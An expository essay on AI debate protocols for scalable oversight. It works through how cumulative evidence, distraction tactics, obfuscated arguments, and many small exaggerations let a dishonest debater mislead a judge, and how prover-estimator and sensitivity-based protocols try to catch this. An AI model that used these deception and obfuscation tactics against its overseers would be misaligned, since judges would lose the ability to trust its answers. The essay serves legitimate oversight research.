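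Some questions are hard for both sides. An example is whether a lamp is lit when it is connected to ten switches, any of which turns it on or off when flipped. A judge who knows the positions of nine switches has learned nothing about whether the lamp is lit, since the tenth could reverse the answer. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal all ten positions, the judge stays at 50% and both debaters do best by answering 50%, which is unhelpful but not misleading.

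A judge who expects almost all the switches to be down will be less cautious. Each time a debater reveals one that is up, the judge goes from near certainty that the lamp is lit to near certainty that it is dark, or back again, so whoever speaks last may win. Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple check for this problem, which is to see how much the result depends on who speaks first. If it depends heavily on that, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

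However, passing the check doesn't show that a debate is sound. When the evidence is independent, each side reveals its strongest facts whoever goes first, so reversing the order doesn't change the result. Alice's point about the railway would beat Bob's forty details in either order, so the debate would pass the check even though it had put the probability of forgery 87 percentage points too high.

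### Using up the other side's time

A dishonest debater can also use up some of the opponent's limited arguments. Kovařík and Carey describe distracting evidence, which seems damaging until somebody explains it. In their model, one feature may reveal an unlikely problem and another may reveal an equally unlikely solution. At first, the two possibilities cancel out in the judge's estimate. When one debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls sharply, and the other debater has to use a turn to reveal the solution.

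Alice might point out, for example, that the letter's watermark belongs to a paper mill that closed two years before the letter's date. This is true, but a local stationer went on selling the mill's paper for a decade. Bob has to explain this, and after one turn each the judge is no closer to a decision than before.

This exchange hurts Bob much more than Alice. With twenty facts each, Bob should win, because his twenty details have a combined strength of 4 and the railway has a strength of only 3. But Alice has nineteen turns to spare after she mentions the railway. If she can find six distractions, Bob has to spend six turns answering them and has time for only fourteen details. Their combined strength is 2.8, so the judge ends up at 55% for forgery. If Bob needed three facts to explain each distraction, Alice would need only two distractions.

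Bob could distract Alice in the same way, but he would have to give up a detail each time, while she has nothing else to do with her turns. He might also ignore a distraction if it would hurt his case less than another detail would help it. Alice would therefore look for distractions that are alarming and slow to explain. The limit helps a debater with one strong argument, because the argument fits easily and leaves time for obstruction.

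### When the later considerations can't matter much

Kovařík and Carey also prove a more encouraging result for questions on which each successive feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. The first feature can change the answer by at most half of the answer's full range, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. In this version of the game, a debater reveals a feature gradually, and each turn halves the interval in which its value could lie.

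A debater can then bring the judge close to the truth even if the opponent reveals nothing useful, by spending most turns on the early features and a few on later ones. After 1 + 2 + … + n turns per debater, the error is at most (n + 2) / 2^(n+1) of the full range. With 36 turns each, n is 8 and the error is at most about 2%. Kovařík and Carey simplify this bound to 1 / 2^√N, with the square root rounded down to a whole number. This is slightly too low for short debates, since it gives 1.6% for 36 turns and their argument supports only 2%.

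The guarantee depends on an assumption that rules out most cumulative cases. If each feature matters half as much as the one before, all the features after the fifth could together change the answer by only 1/32 of its range, so the judge can safely ignore them, however many there are. But if forty considerations have equal weight, the thirty-five that remain after the judge has heard five still account for seven-eighths of the possible change.

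Kovařík and Carey chose halving because it makes the mathematics simple, and they attach little importance to the particular weights. They argue that a judge who knows how much each consideration could matter can calculate how wrong the result might be. With forty equal considerations, the judge would find that five are far too few.

### The pixel experiment of 2018

Kovařík and Carey modeled feature debate on the handwritten digits experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge was a small neural network. When the judge saw six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4% if they were picked at random and 88.9% if the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Going from six pixels to four therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points when the pixels were random, but by less than 4 when the debaters chose them.

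These comparisons somewhat favor debate, because the judge in the debates only compared the two digits the players had named, while the judge given random pixels had to choose among all ten. Irving and colleagues partly made up for this by trying all nine possible lies for each image and counting the liar as the winner if any of them worked. When the judge could choose among all ten digits in the debates too, the honest player won only 59.7% of the four-pixel games.

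The results also fit Kovařík and Carey's check on speaking order. When the players named their digits in advance, the honest player won 87.4% of the six-pixel games when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. In the less accurate version, where the liar could change its answer, the honest player won 67.4% when moving first and 81.5% when moving second.

The experiment is weak evidence about how people would weigh many small considerations, because the network added up the pixels using weights it had learned from random pixels, and players could not refute a pixel.

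The players also lacked an especially strong kind of evidence, because they could reveal only the white pixels that made up the digit. A black pixel in the right place can show that a digit is not an 8, but the honest player could not reveal one and had to accumulate white pixels that often fitted both digits. Irving and colleagues think this restriction is probably why successful lies so often involved an 8 or a 9, as when the liar passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

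Later experiments replaced the pixels with short quotations from a text that the judge could not read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes mixed results. Debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when OpenAI's GPT-4 did. In another experiment, self-play training improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. A few quoted lines can settle some questions about a text, but a question about a character's motives might depend on dozens of remarks scattered through the book. A debater would then have to choose which ones to show the judge.

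## Stating the total and challenging a part

Bob lost the short debates about the poet's letter because he had to present his details one at a time. He could instead state what they all add up to and let Alice look for a mistake. Irving and colleagues suggest this for questions that depend on several lines of evidence. One debater summarizes all the evidence, the other may challenge any part of the summary, and the debate narrows to a single consideration. The judge never hears most of Bob's details, but Bob gets credit for them because Alice could have challenged any of them.

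### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues explain the procedure with the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit, which involves no uncertainty. Alice states the total and says how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, so the rest must lie in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime.

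Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She correctly puts four of them between 1 and 8, which commits her to three between 9 and 16. Bob challenges that figure. Alice says that one lies between 9 and 12 and two lie between 13 and 16, and Bob challenges the second claim. She now needs a prime besides 13, so she says that one of 15 and 16 is prime. Bob challenges this too, which forces her to say which one, and the judge can see that neither is prime.

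However long the range is, the judge only does simple arithmetic and tests whether one number is prime. For the numbers up to 10^100, the debate would take 333 halvings, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would take roughly 10^50 steps. The debate reduces only the judge's work. Alice still has to know the right counts and Bob has to know which of hers is wrong, so the example assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

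### Thirty details and a claimed total

Suppose Bob now has thirty independent details about the letter, each with a strength of 0.1. (As before, strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio.) Their strengths add up to 3, which takes the judge from even odds to about 20 to 1 that the letter is genuine. Bob states this total, and Alice can dispute it by asking him to split it between two groups of fifteen details. Each time, she picks a group and he splits it, so the number of details in dispute falls from 15 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

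Five halvings are therefore enough to narrow thirty details to one. A thousand details would need ten halvings, and a million would need twenty. Irving and colleagues still consider this a drawback, because even a question about the average of a large data set requires a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The debaters must also know the subtotal for every group and describe the groups in a way the judge can understand. "The details about spelling" is a clearer group than "the eight details that Alice disputes", which might have nothing else in common. Bob could shorten the debate by splitting his details into five groups of six and then splitting one group into single details. This would take two exchanges instead of five, though he would state eleven figures instead of ten.

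When the debate reaches a single detail, Alice should not win just because the detail is weak. Stating confidences, as Irving and colleagues suggest, helps because an opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. If Bob gives the misspelling a strength of 0.1, Alice has to show that it is worth less.

This makes single-point refutation much fairer to a cumulative case, but one detail can't always show whether a stated confidence was too high. Suppose Bob says he is 95% sure that each of twenty details is accurate. He should expect one to be wrong. If his confidence is justified and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong about 26% of the time, and five or more only about once in 400 debates. Five errors would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence, while one error is what he predicted. But if the debate narrows to one detail, the judge can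 see only one error. If that is enough to defeat Bob, the judge is applying the original rule again. The judge could instead record how often Bob's 95% claims are right over many debates, as people do with weather forecasts.

### One large lie and thirty small ones

Suppose Bob wants to claim a total of 6 instead of 3, which would raise the odds from 20 to 1 to about 400 to 1. He could describe twenty-nine details honestly and claim a strength of 3.1 for the other one. Or he could double the strength of every detail, from 0.1 to 0.2. The two lies have the same effect on the total, but they look very different as the debate narrows:

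| Details in dispute | True strength | Claimed with one large lie | Claimed with thirty small lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

Alice can follow the large lie through every halving, and at each step Bob's claim is still too high by 3. At the end, Bob has to argue that the way the poet folded his paper is better evidence than the railway. With small lies, each halving leaves less of the total exaggeration in dispute, so the debate ends where the exaggeration is hardest to see.

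A strength of 0.1 might describe a habit that appears in 55% of the poet's genuine letters and 50% of forgeries. For a strength of 0.2, the habit would have to appear in about 61% of the genuine letters. Even if everybody agreed on the figure for forgeries, the judge would need about 400 genuine letters to tell 55% from 61% with reasonable reliability. Without that many, the judge has only a rough impression of how common the habit is.

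Even a judge's rough impression can give Alice a small advantage. Suppose the judge's estimates of strength are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge sides with the debater whose figure is closer to the estimate. If Alice correctly says 0.1 and Bob says 0.2, Alice wins about 57% of the time. That might be enough to teach agents honesty over many thousands of debates. But if the judge penalizes only clear exaggerations, Bob can safely add 0.1 to every figure he gives.

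The problem is worse if the judge's errors all go the same way. A judge who overrates every weak detail by 0.1 would side with Bob's inflated figure about 57% of the time, and agents would learn to give totals that are 3 too high. With a hundred details, the same bias would inflate the total by 10 and the odds by a factor of about 22,000. The judge therefore needs to make smaller errors on each part when the cumulative case is larger.

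Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. An honest opponent can sometimes expose this by pointing to some quantity that random variation should not have moved so far, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a quantity always exists.

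Alice could try something similar by pointing out that all thirty of Bob's figures are higher than hers. If his errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all thirty would favor him would be about one in a billion. But Bob can reply that Alice has lowered all thirty of hers, and the judge would have to know the right figures to tell which of them is exaggerating.

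Testing the total is more promising than testing the details. Suppose the judge has 100 letters of known origin, drawn from a collection that is half genuine and half forged, whose details really are as strong in total as those in the disputed letter. About five of the 100 should be forgeries if the true total is 3, and probably none if it is 6. The exaggeration is largest in the total, so this test needs fewer letters than a test of one detail. However, such a collection may not exist for an unusual question, and people need the most help with unusual questions.

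Similar errors can accumulate in long computations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers computations that rely on many uncertain human judgments. Over T steps, a shift of about 1/T in each judgment can change the final result by an amount that doesn't shrink as T grows. The paper therefore requires that small shifts in the judgments have only a limited effect on the result. Later protocols also restrict how much a conclusion may depend on small errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recommends being suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims.

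### When the parts do not add up

Irving and colleagues say their procedure works "perfectly" when a simple operation like addition combines the considerations, but that it may not give the right outcome in general. With addition, a wrong total means at least one part is wrong, so Alice always has something to challenge. If the considerations affect one another, every part can be right while the total is wrong.

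In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, Prakken (2005) concludes that the strength of a combination of reasons cannot, in general, be calculated from the strengths of its parts. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but some runners mind hot rain less than either heat or rain alone, and others may enjoy it so much that the combination is a reason to go. Evidence can interact in the same way. Two witnesses who tell the same story may be less convincing than one if they belong to a group whose members are more likely to support each other's false statements than their true ones.

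The rare expert forger who always reproduces all ten of the poet's traits is a similar case. Finding the first seven traits in a letter raises the judge's odds that it is genuine from even to about 10.6 to 1. Each of the next three lowers the odds, and after all ten they are about 5.5 to 1, because such a close match begins to suggest the expert. If Bob adds up the ten traits' separate strengths, he gets odds of 58 to 1, and Alice can't find an error in any of those strengths.

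Some interactions are harder to express as a discount. In an example Prakken takes from the theory of legal evidence, someone commits a murder in a house at 4:45. Two witnesses saw the suspect enter at 4:30, and a third saw him leave at 5:00. Together, their statements suggest that he was there at the time of the murder. An opponent could attack this inference with evidence that he also left at 4:40. All three witnesses might still be right, since he could have come back before 5:00. A debate that narrowed to one witness's statement would miss this objection.

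### When one attack defeats everything

Prakken was trying to add this kind of weighing to a formal theory of argument that lacks it. The theory, from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, leaving out their content and strength. Dung bases his rule for defending an argument on the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. A set of arguments can defend one of its members if it attacks every argument that attacks that member.

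Suppose the railway argument attacks each of Bob's thirty details and nothing attacks the railway argument. All thirty fail, even though they support the same conclusion. If each detail attacks the railway argument in return, it is defensible to accept either the railway argument or all thirty details. In Dung's theory, a cautious reasoner accepts none of them. The result would be the same if Bob had only one detail, because the theory doesn't count the arguments on each side.

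The theory is still useful for working out which arguments survive a series of objections, but it needs an addition to represent a cumulative case. Verheij, who worked on law and formal argument, wanted it to allow for arguments that lose separately but win together. He noted that the philosopher John Pollock had called this idea natural but denied that it happens. *Arguments and Defeat* illustrates it with a judge who would not punish a first offender for a robbery alone or for injuring somebody alone, but might punish him if he had done both.

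Prakken explains why this is hard to formalize. Suppose argument C defeats arguments A and B individually, but A and B together defeat C. If a combination fails whenever one of its parts fails, C can win by defeating A and B one at a time. Prakken avoids this by combining the reasons on each side before comparing the two sides. An opponent can still remove a reason by showing that it is false or irrelevant, leaving the others in place, but cannot dismiss a reason just because there is a stronger one on the other side.

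In one of Prakken's examples, four witnesses support a claim and two deny it. Two of the supporting witnesses turn out to have conferred, and one of the denying witnesses has lied in earlier testimony. Removing the unreliable witnesses leaves two against one. Prakken's logic doesn't determine which side should win, because that depends on separate information about how strong each combination of witnesses is. Modgil and Bench-Capon likewise add preferences between sets of arguments to a framework based on Dung's, but somebody still has to supply those preferences.

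A debate judge could use the same distinction. Alice could remove the folded paper from Bob's case by showing that the poet never folded his letters that way, but not by saying that the railway is better evidence, since Bob never claimed otherwise. The judge would then compare the railway with whatever remained of Bob's case.

### What a debater could say about interactions

The judge would still have to know how much Bob's remaining details are worth together. Bob can make the addition correct by stating what each trait adds to the ones before it. In the example of the expert forger, the first trait has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but the tenth has a ratio of only 0.69 once the judge knows about the other nine. Multiplying these ten ratios gives the correct odds of 5.5 to 1, so Alice can again find any error in the total by looking for an error in one part.

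But the tenth ratio is then harder to check, because the judge needs to know how often the tenth trait appears in forgeries that already have the other nine. The figure is about 88%, because most of those forgeries are the expert's, but a judge who thinks about forgeries in general would say 40%. The order also matters, since any of the ten traits could come last and have a ratio of 0.69. Bob would have to fix the order before the debate so that he couldn't move whichever trait Alice challenged to the front.

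He could also list the interactions as separate items. Thirty details form 435 pairs, which makes 465 items in total, and nine halvings are enough to search them. If larger combinations matter too, there are more than a billion items, but searching them takes only thirty halvings. The debate would still be short, but it might end with a claim that a judge almost certainly couldn't check, about the extra effect of seventeen particular details appearing together, beyond the effects of every smaller combination of them.

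A more practical method is to group the details by source. If six of them come from the same published letter that a forger could have copied, Bob can give the group a single strength and add it to the strengths of the other groups. The judge then needs to consider how a forger might have used each source, but can ignore interactions within each group. This works if the groups are independent, which Alice can dispute.

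Alice can also challenge the addition by arguing that all thirty details have a common source. The judge may be able to check whether that source exists, but its effect on the total is harder to estimate. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, Bob's odds of 20 to 1 fall to about 2.2 to 1 if the average correlation is 0.1, and to about 1.4 to 1 if it is 0.3. Alice and Bob could therefore agree about every detail and disagree only about whether the correlation is closer to 0 or 0.1, and the answer would largely determine how strong Bob's case is.

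Irving and colleagues expected this kind of difficulty. They suggest that arguments may combine lines of evidence correctly only if the judge understands probabilistic reasoning. They warn that a debater who relies on a formula for correlated evidence must first convince the judge that the formula is sound, which might be impossible.

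## Protocols that test how much a conclusion depends on each point

Alice could choose the half containing Bob's one large lie at every halving because she knew the true strength of each detail. A debater who doesn't know where the opponent's mistake is can't tell which half to choose. Researchers have since designed protocols for this situation that treat cumulative cases very differently from chains.

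### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew too little physics to solve them. The experimenters fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could often produce an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw.

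Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. An honest debater can cite a quick test showing that it has factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can then split each range again.

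A similar trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The debater can split each statement again in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting statements will be false. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, and an opponent who picks one at random finds the false one about once in a thousand debates.

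The honest debater can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that only one debater trusts, and a step that looks fine. In the physics debates, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This is possible if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. A chain of a thousand steps is neither short nor robust, but a cumulative case can be robust even when it is long, so obfuscation gives designers a reason to favor cumulative cases. Barnes and Christiano also believed, though, that many important decisions have no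 justification that is short or robust enough.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, in which nobody has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks the sub-claim to discuss next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that sub-claim in turn, and they continue until they reach a question the judge can answer directly. Earlier designs let the opponent choose which point to attack, but here Alice chooses, and she disputes Bob's estimates of her own sub-claims.

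Each round compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new figures for its parts. Suppose he gave the claim 30%, but his figures for the parts imply 60%. If Alice said 30% was too low, she gains in proportion to the difference, 0.3, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new figures. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in a late round still gains overall. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

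Rewards that depend on the size of an error avoid a problem that Barnes and Christiano encountered. Suppose an honest debater says something is 98% likely and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each step is 90% likely and that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. To earn a reward, Alice has to name a step where he is wrong, but she can't find the false one, and for a true step his 90% is too low by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01.

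Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, though he may need much more computation than she does. The amount depends on the length of the question, the number of levels and the precision required, and grows especially fast with the number of sub-claims. For q sub-claims, the bound in their proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^27 for thirty. Bob might need far less computation in practice, but the proof provides little assurance for a case with thirty separate details unless Alice can gather them into a few groups.

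### Why a true chain can look like a hidden lie

Bob can use the same method dishonestly. If all ten of Alice's steps are true, he can still say that each is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. Alice knows that every step is true, but she can again show an error of only 0.1 in any of his figures. The protocol can't distinguish this debate from the one in which she was hiding a flaw.

A robust claim makes this much harder for him. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them really do. A majority is 50, so the claim would be false only if at least 17 of those 66 did not support the drug. If Bob insists that the claim is false, his probabilities for the 66 studies must be too low by at least 17/66 on average, or about 0.26. Alice can pick the study he has doubted most and collect the reward.

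*Stability* measures this difference. A split into sub-claims is ρ-stable if errors in the sub-claims grow by a factor of at most ρ when they reach the conclusion. If each answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. ρ is 10 for the chain of ten and about 4 for the 66 studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced this definition in July 2026, when they corrected their main theorem, to replace one based on conditional probabilities that turned out not to work.

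An honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of a reward, because Bob can defeat an unstable one with many small doubts, even if it is true. Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so Alice does not gain from one on average. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a company might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use for research. An unstable question would get no answer, which is safe but unhelpful if it happens often. They don't yet know how to show that most research questions are stable, so they leave that piece of evidence blank.

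In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report a proof that a stable argument, as defined earlier, exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The method combines the evidence by majority vote, so a few failures don't change the result. But the judge needs some reason to think the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person could tell this even for three pieces.

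The first attempt to train models this way, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), also went badly. They trained small language models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, to debate questions about long passages. Training did not reliably improve Bob's probabilities, and it barely changed Alice's behavior with the smallest model. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, while Bob's probabilities stayed near 50%. The debates were short and Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They did show that rewards that favor honesty in theory may fail to teach it.

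### Checking one point at random

*Fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the theory of computation, turns out to be the same quantity as stability. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses this to dispense with Bob's probabilities. Before the debate, everybody agrees on an aggregator, which is the rule that turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the main claim. The rule might be "all must be true" or "most must be true". They also set a limit ρ on sensitivity and a number of levels d. The debate then runs as follows:

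1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and answers each one yes or no. If the aggregator doesn't turn these into her main answer, she loses immediately.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the new main question, and Alice splits it in turn.
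5. After d levels, the judge answers the one question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and loses if it doesn't.

Suppose Alice claims that most published papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and says that 66 out of 99 do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking one she got wrong. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it might be as low as 2%.

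To define the measure, take Alice's answers and call a set of sub-claims a *sensitive block* if reversing all the answers in the set would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight:

- Maximize the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B,
- where every w_B is at least 0,
- and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

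Suppose a liar chooses at random which sub-claims to falsify. The liar must always falsify enough to change the conclusion, but wants each sub-claim to be false as rarely as possible. If the best plan makes each one false at most a quarter of the time, the fractional block sensitivity is 4. In a chain of ten steps, the liar needs to falsify only one, chosen at random, so each step is false a tenth of the time and the fractional block sensitivity is 10.

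Bob solves the dual of the liar's problem. He gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and minimizes the total weight. By linear programming duality, this minimum equals the liar's largest total. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. Any set of errors that changes the conclusion has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks an error with probability at least 1/ρ.

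Bob's weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice argues that the poet's letter is a forgery, using the railway argument with a strength of 3 and ten lesser signs with a strength of 0.2 each. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if the surviving points total at least 3.5. Losing either the railway argument or eight of the lesser signs would overturn the conclusion. Bob therefore gives the railway argument a weight of 1 and each lesser sign a weight of 1/8, for a total of 2.25. He checks the railway argument 44% of the time and each lesser sign about 6% of the time. The striking argument gets more scrutiny because more of the conclusion depends on it.

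### How many checks are enough

If Alice's main answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim that she also answered wrongly. The same holds at each level down to the judge's question, so one run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^−d. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and d = 2 levels, this probability is at least 1 in 16, and 47 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean answering 9,801 questions.

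In the newer protocol, this guarantee holds for every question and against every strategy Alice might use, and honest play is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy there depends on how Alice plays.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose the argument has d levels of splits, each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. For any procedure that checks at most m of these questions, there is a situation where the correct answer is reversed but the procedure's chance of accepting Alice's claim changes by at most m/ρ^d. To be right at least 95% of the time in both situations, the procedure needs at least 0.9ρ^d checks. With a sensitivity of 4 and two levels, that means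 at least 15 checks, including Bob's as well as the judge's. Other protocols remove nearly all this work for the judge, but they require the debaters to go through the whole argument.

When the aggregator requires k true sub-claims and Alice says that n are true, the sensitivity is n / (n − k + 1). The denominator is the smallest number of her answers that must be wrong if the conclusion is false. In the table below, the value for the chain and the rounded value of 4 for a two-thirds majority come from the paper. The other two values follow from the definition, though the paper says that Bob has to check all 50 papers in the close case.

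| Alice's case | Sensitivity | Source of value | Lowest chance of catching a lie, one level | Lowest chance, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive point that the judge can check | 1 | derived | 100% | 100% |
| A majority, with 66 of 99 papers in favor | 66/17, about 4 | paper (rounded) | 26% | 1.7% |
| A chain of ten steps | 10 | paper | 10% | 0.1% |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 papers in favor | 50 | derived | 2% | 0.0008% |

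The three-level figures assume that every sub-claim rests on a case of the same kind. They show how quickly the differences grow when, for example, a paper's reliability itself depends on a long chain of steps.

So these rules make long chains and thin majorities hard to defend, while single points that a judge can check and cumulative cases with more support than they need are easier to defend. A debater no longer has to drop true points to keep the case short, because an extra supporting point makes the conclusion less sensitive to errors in the others. With 66 supporting papers, adding one more lowers the sensitivity from about 3.9 to 3.7.

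### Claiming less than the evidence supports

A cumulative case is robust only if its conclusion leaves room for some of the points to fail. Suppose Alice now argues that the letter is genuine, using the twenty equally strong details that together raise even odds to 190 to 1. If she claims only that the odds are at least 10 to 1, nine details are enough and eleven are to spare. If she claims the full 190 to 1, every detail has to hold, and her case is as fragile as a chain:

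| Odds that Alice claims | Details needed, out of 20 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 to 1 | 9 | 1.7 |
| At least 100 to 1 | 18 | 6.7 |
| The full 190 to 1 | 20 | 20 |

The railway argument has three steps that must all hold, so its sensitivity is 3. Checking the case for authenticity takes Bob less work than checking the railway argument if Alice claims odds of 10 to 1, but not if she claims 100 to 1. Agents trained under these rules would therefore learn to understate a cumulative case. This is better than leaving out most of the evidence, but a user who wanted the actual odds would get only a cautious lower limit.

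Choosing the detail at random also makes an honest mistake less likely to be exposed. When each of the twenty details had a 5% chance of containing an honest mistake, a debater had only a 36% chance of avoiding exposure under the one-flaw rule. If Bob checks one detail at random, Alice has a 95% chance of avoiding it, however many details she presents. She can also concede the details she doubts. Bob's random choice excludes those, because a mistaken concession can't be what makes her conclusion false.

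But Bob makes the random choice in this protocol, and he might cheat. If he knows which detail is wrong, he can always pick that one, and Alice's chance falls back to 36%. The proof doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee that an honest Alice will win assumes that all her answers are correct. Real debaters make mistakes, so the judge, rather than Bob, should draw the sub-claim.

### True arguments that the rules reject

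Under these rules, Alice can't win on a close question, even with the correct answer. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, she is right to say that most do, but her argument has a sensitivity of 50. If only 49 do, she is right to say that most don't, and the sensitivity is again 50. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she loses in both cases. This is reasonable if the judge might easily be wrong about one paper, but unhelpful if all 99 are easy to check.

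The rules also penalize proofs. A proof of 1,024 steps would fail the sensitivity test if Alice presented all its steps at once. She could instead split it in half ten times. Each split would pass, with a sensitivity of only 2, but the chance of catching a false proof in one run may be as low as 1 in 1,024, which is no better than having Bob check one step at random. If the steps raise separate questions, the lower bound rules out any better way of dividing the proof.

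This seems too harsh when the debaters understand the proof well. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes any argument that needs every step to be correct, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first led her to the problem. She pointed out that some long proofs use concepts that would quickly lead a debater to any false lemma. A better protocol might recognize such arguments and trust them despite their fragility. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

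Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims as formal proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. That would help with the thousand-page proof that Irving and colleagues imagined, but not with a long chain of historical or practical reasoning, which no computer can verify line by line.

Some knowledge doesn't fit either kind of argument. Buhl and colleagues worry that people learn some truths from long experience and can't defend them step by step. An experienced researcher may correctly judge an approach unpromising without being able to list the reasons. Newman thought most certainty about concrete facts was like this.

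### What the aggregator and the judge still have to get right

Everyone has to accept the aggregator before the debate starts, and it must give the right answer whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. "Most published papers support it" is easy to apply but may be a poor test of truth. For a letter, the parties would have to agree on how much weight each detail gets and how many details are enough. There may be no such rule for moral considerations, and Buhl and colleagues exclude questions involving value judgments from their argument.

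Shared sources can also make the aggregator wrong. Bob's chance of catching a lie doesn't depend on errors being independent, since the bound covers any set of wrong answers that changes the conclusion. But if an expert forger has reproduced all twenty of the poet's habits, every sub-claim can be true, and an aggregator that treats the habits as independent evidence can still reach the wrong conclusion.

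Selection causes the same difficulty unless the list of sub-claims is complete. If the 99 papers are all the papers in the field, Alice has to give an answer for the unfavorable ones too. Under the protocol, the aggregator can reject a split that people can't easily verify, so it could require a complete list. That works for a published literature, but nobody has a complete list of everything that bears on whether a letter is genuine.

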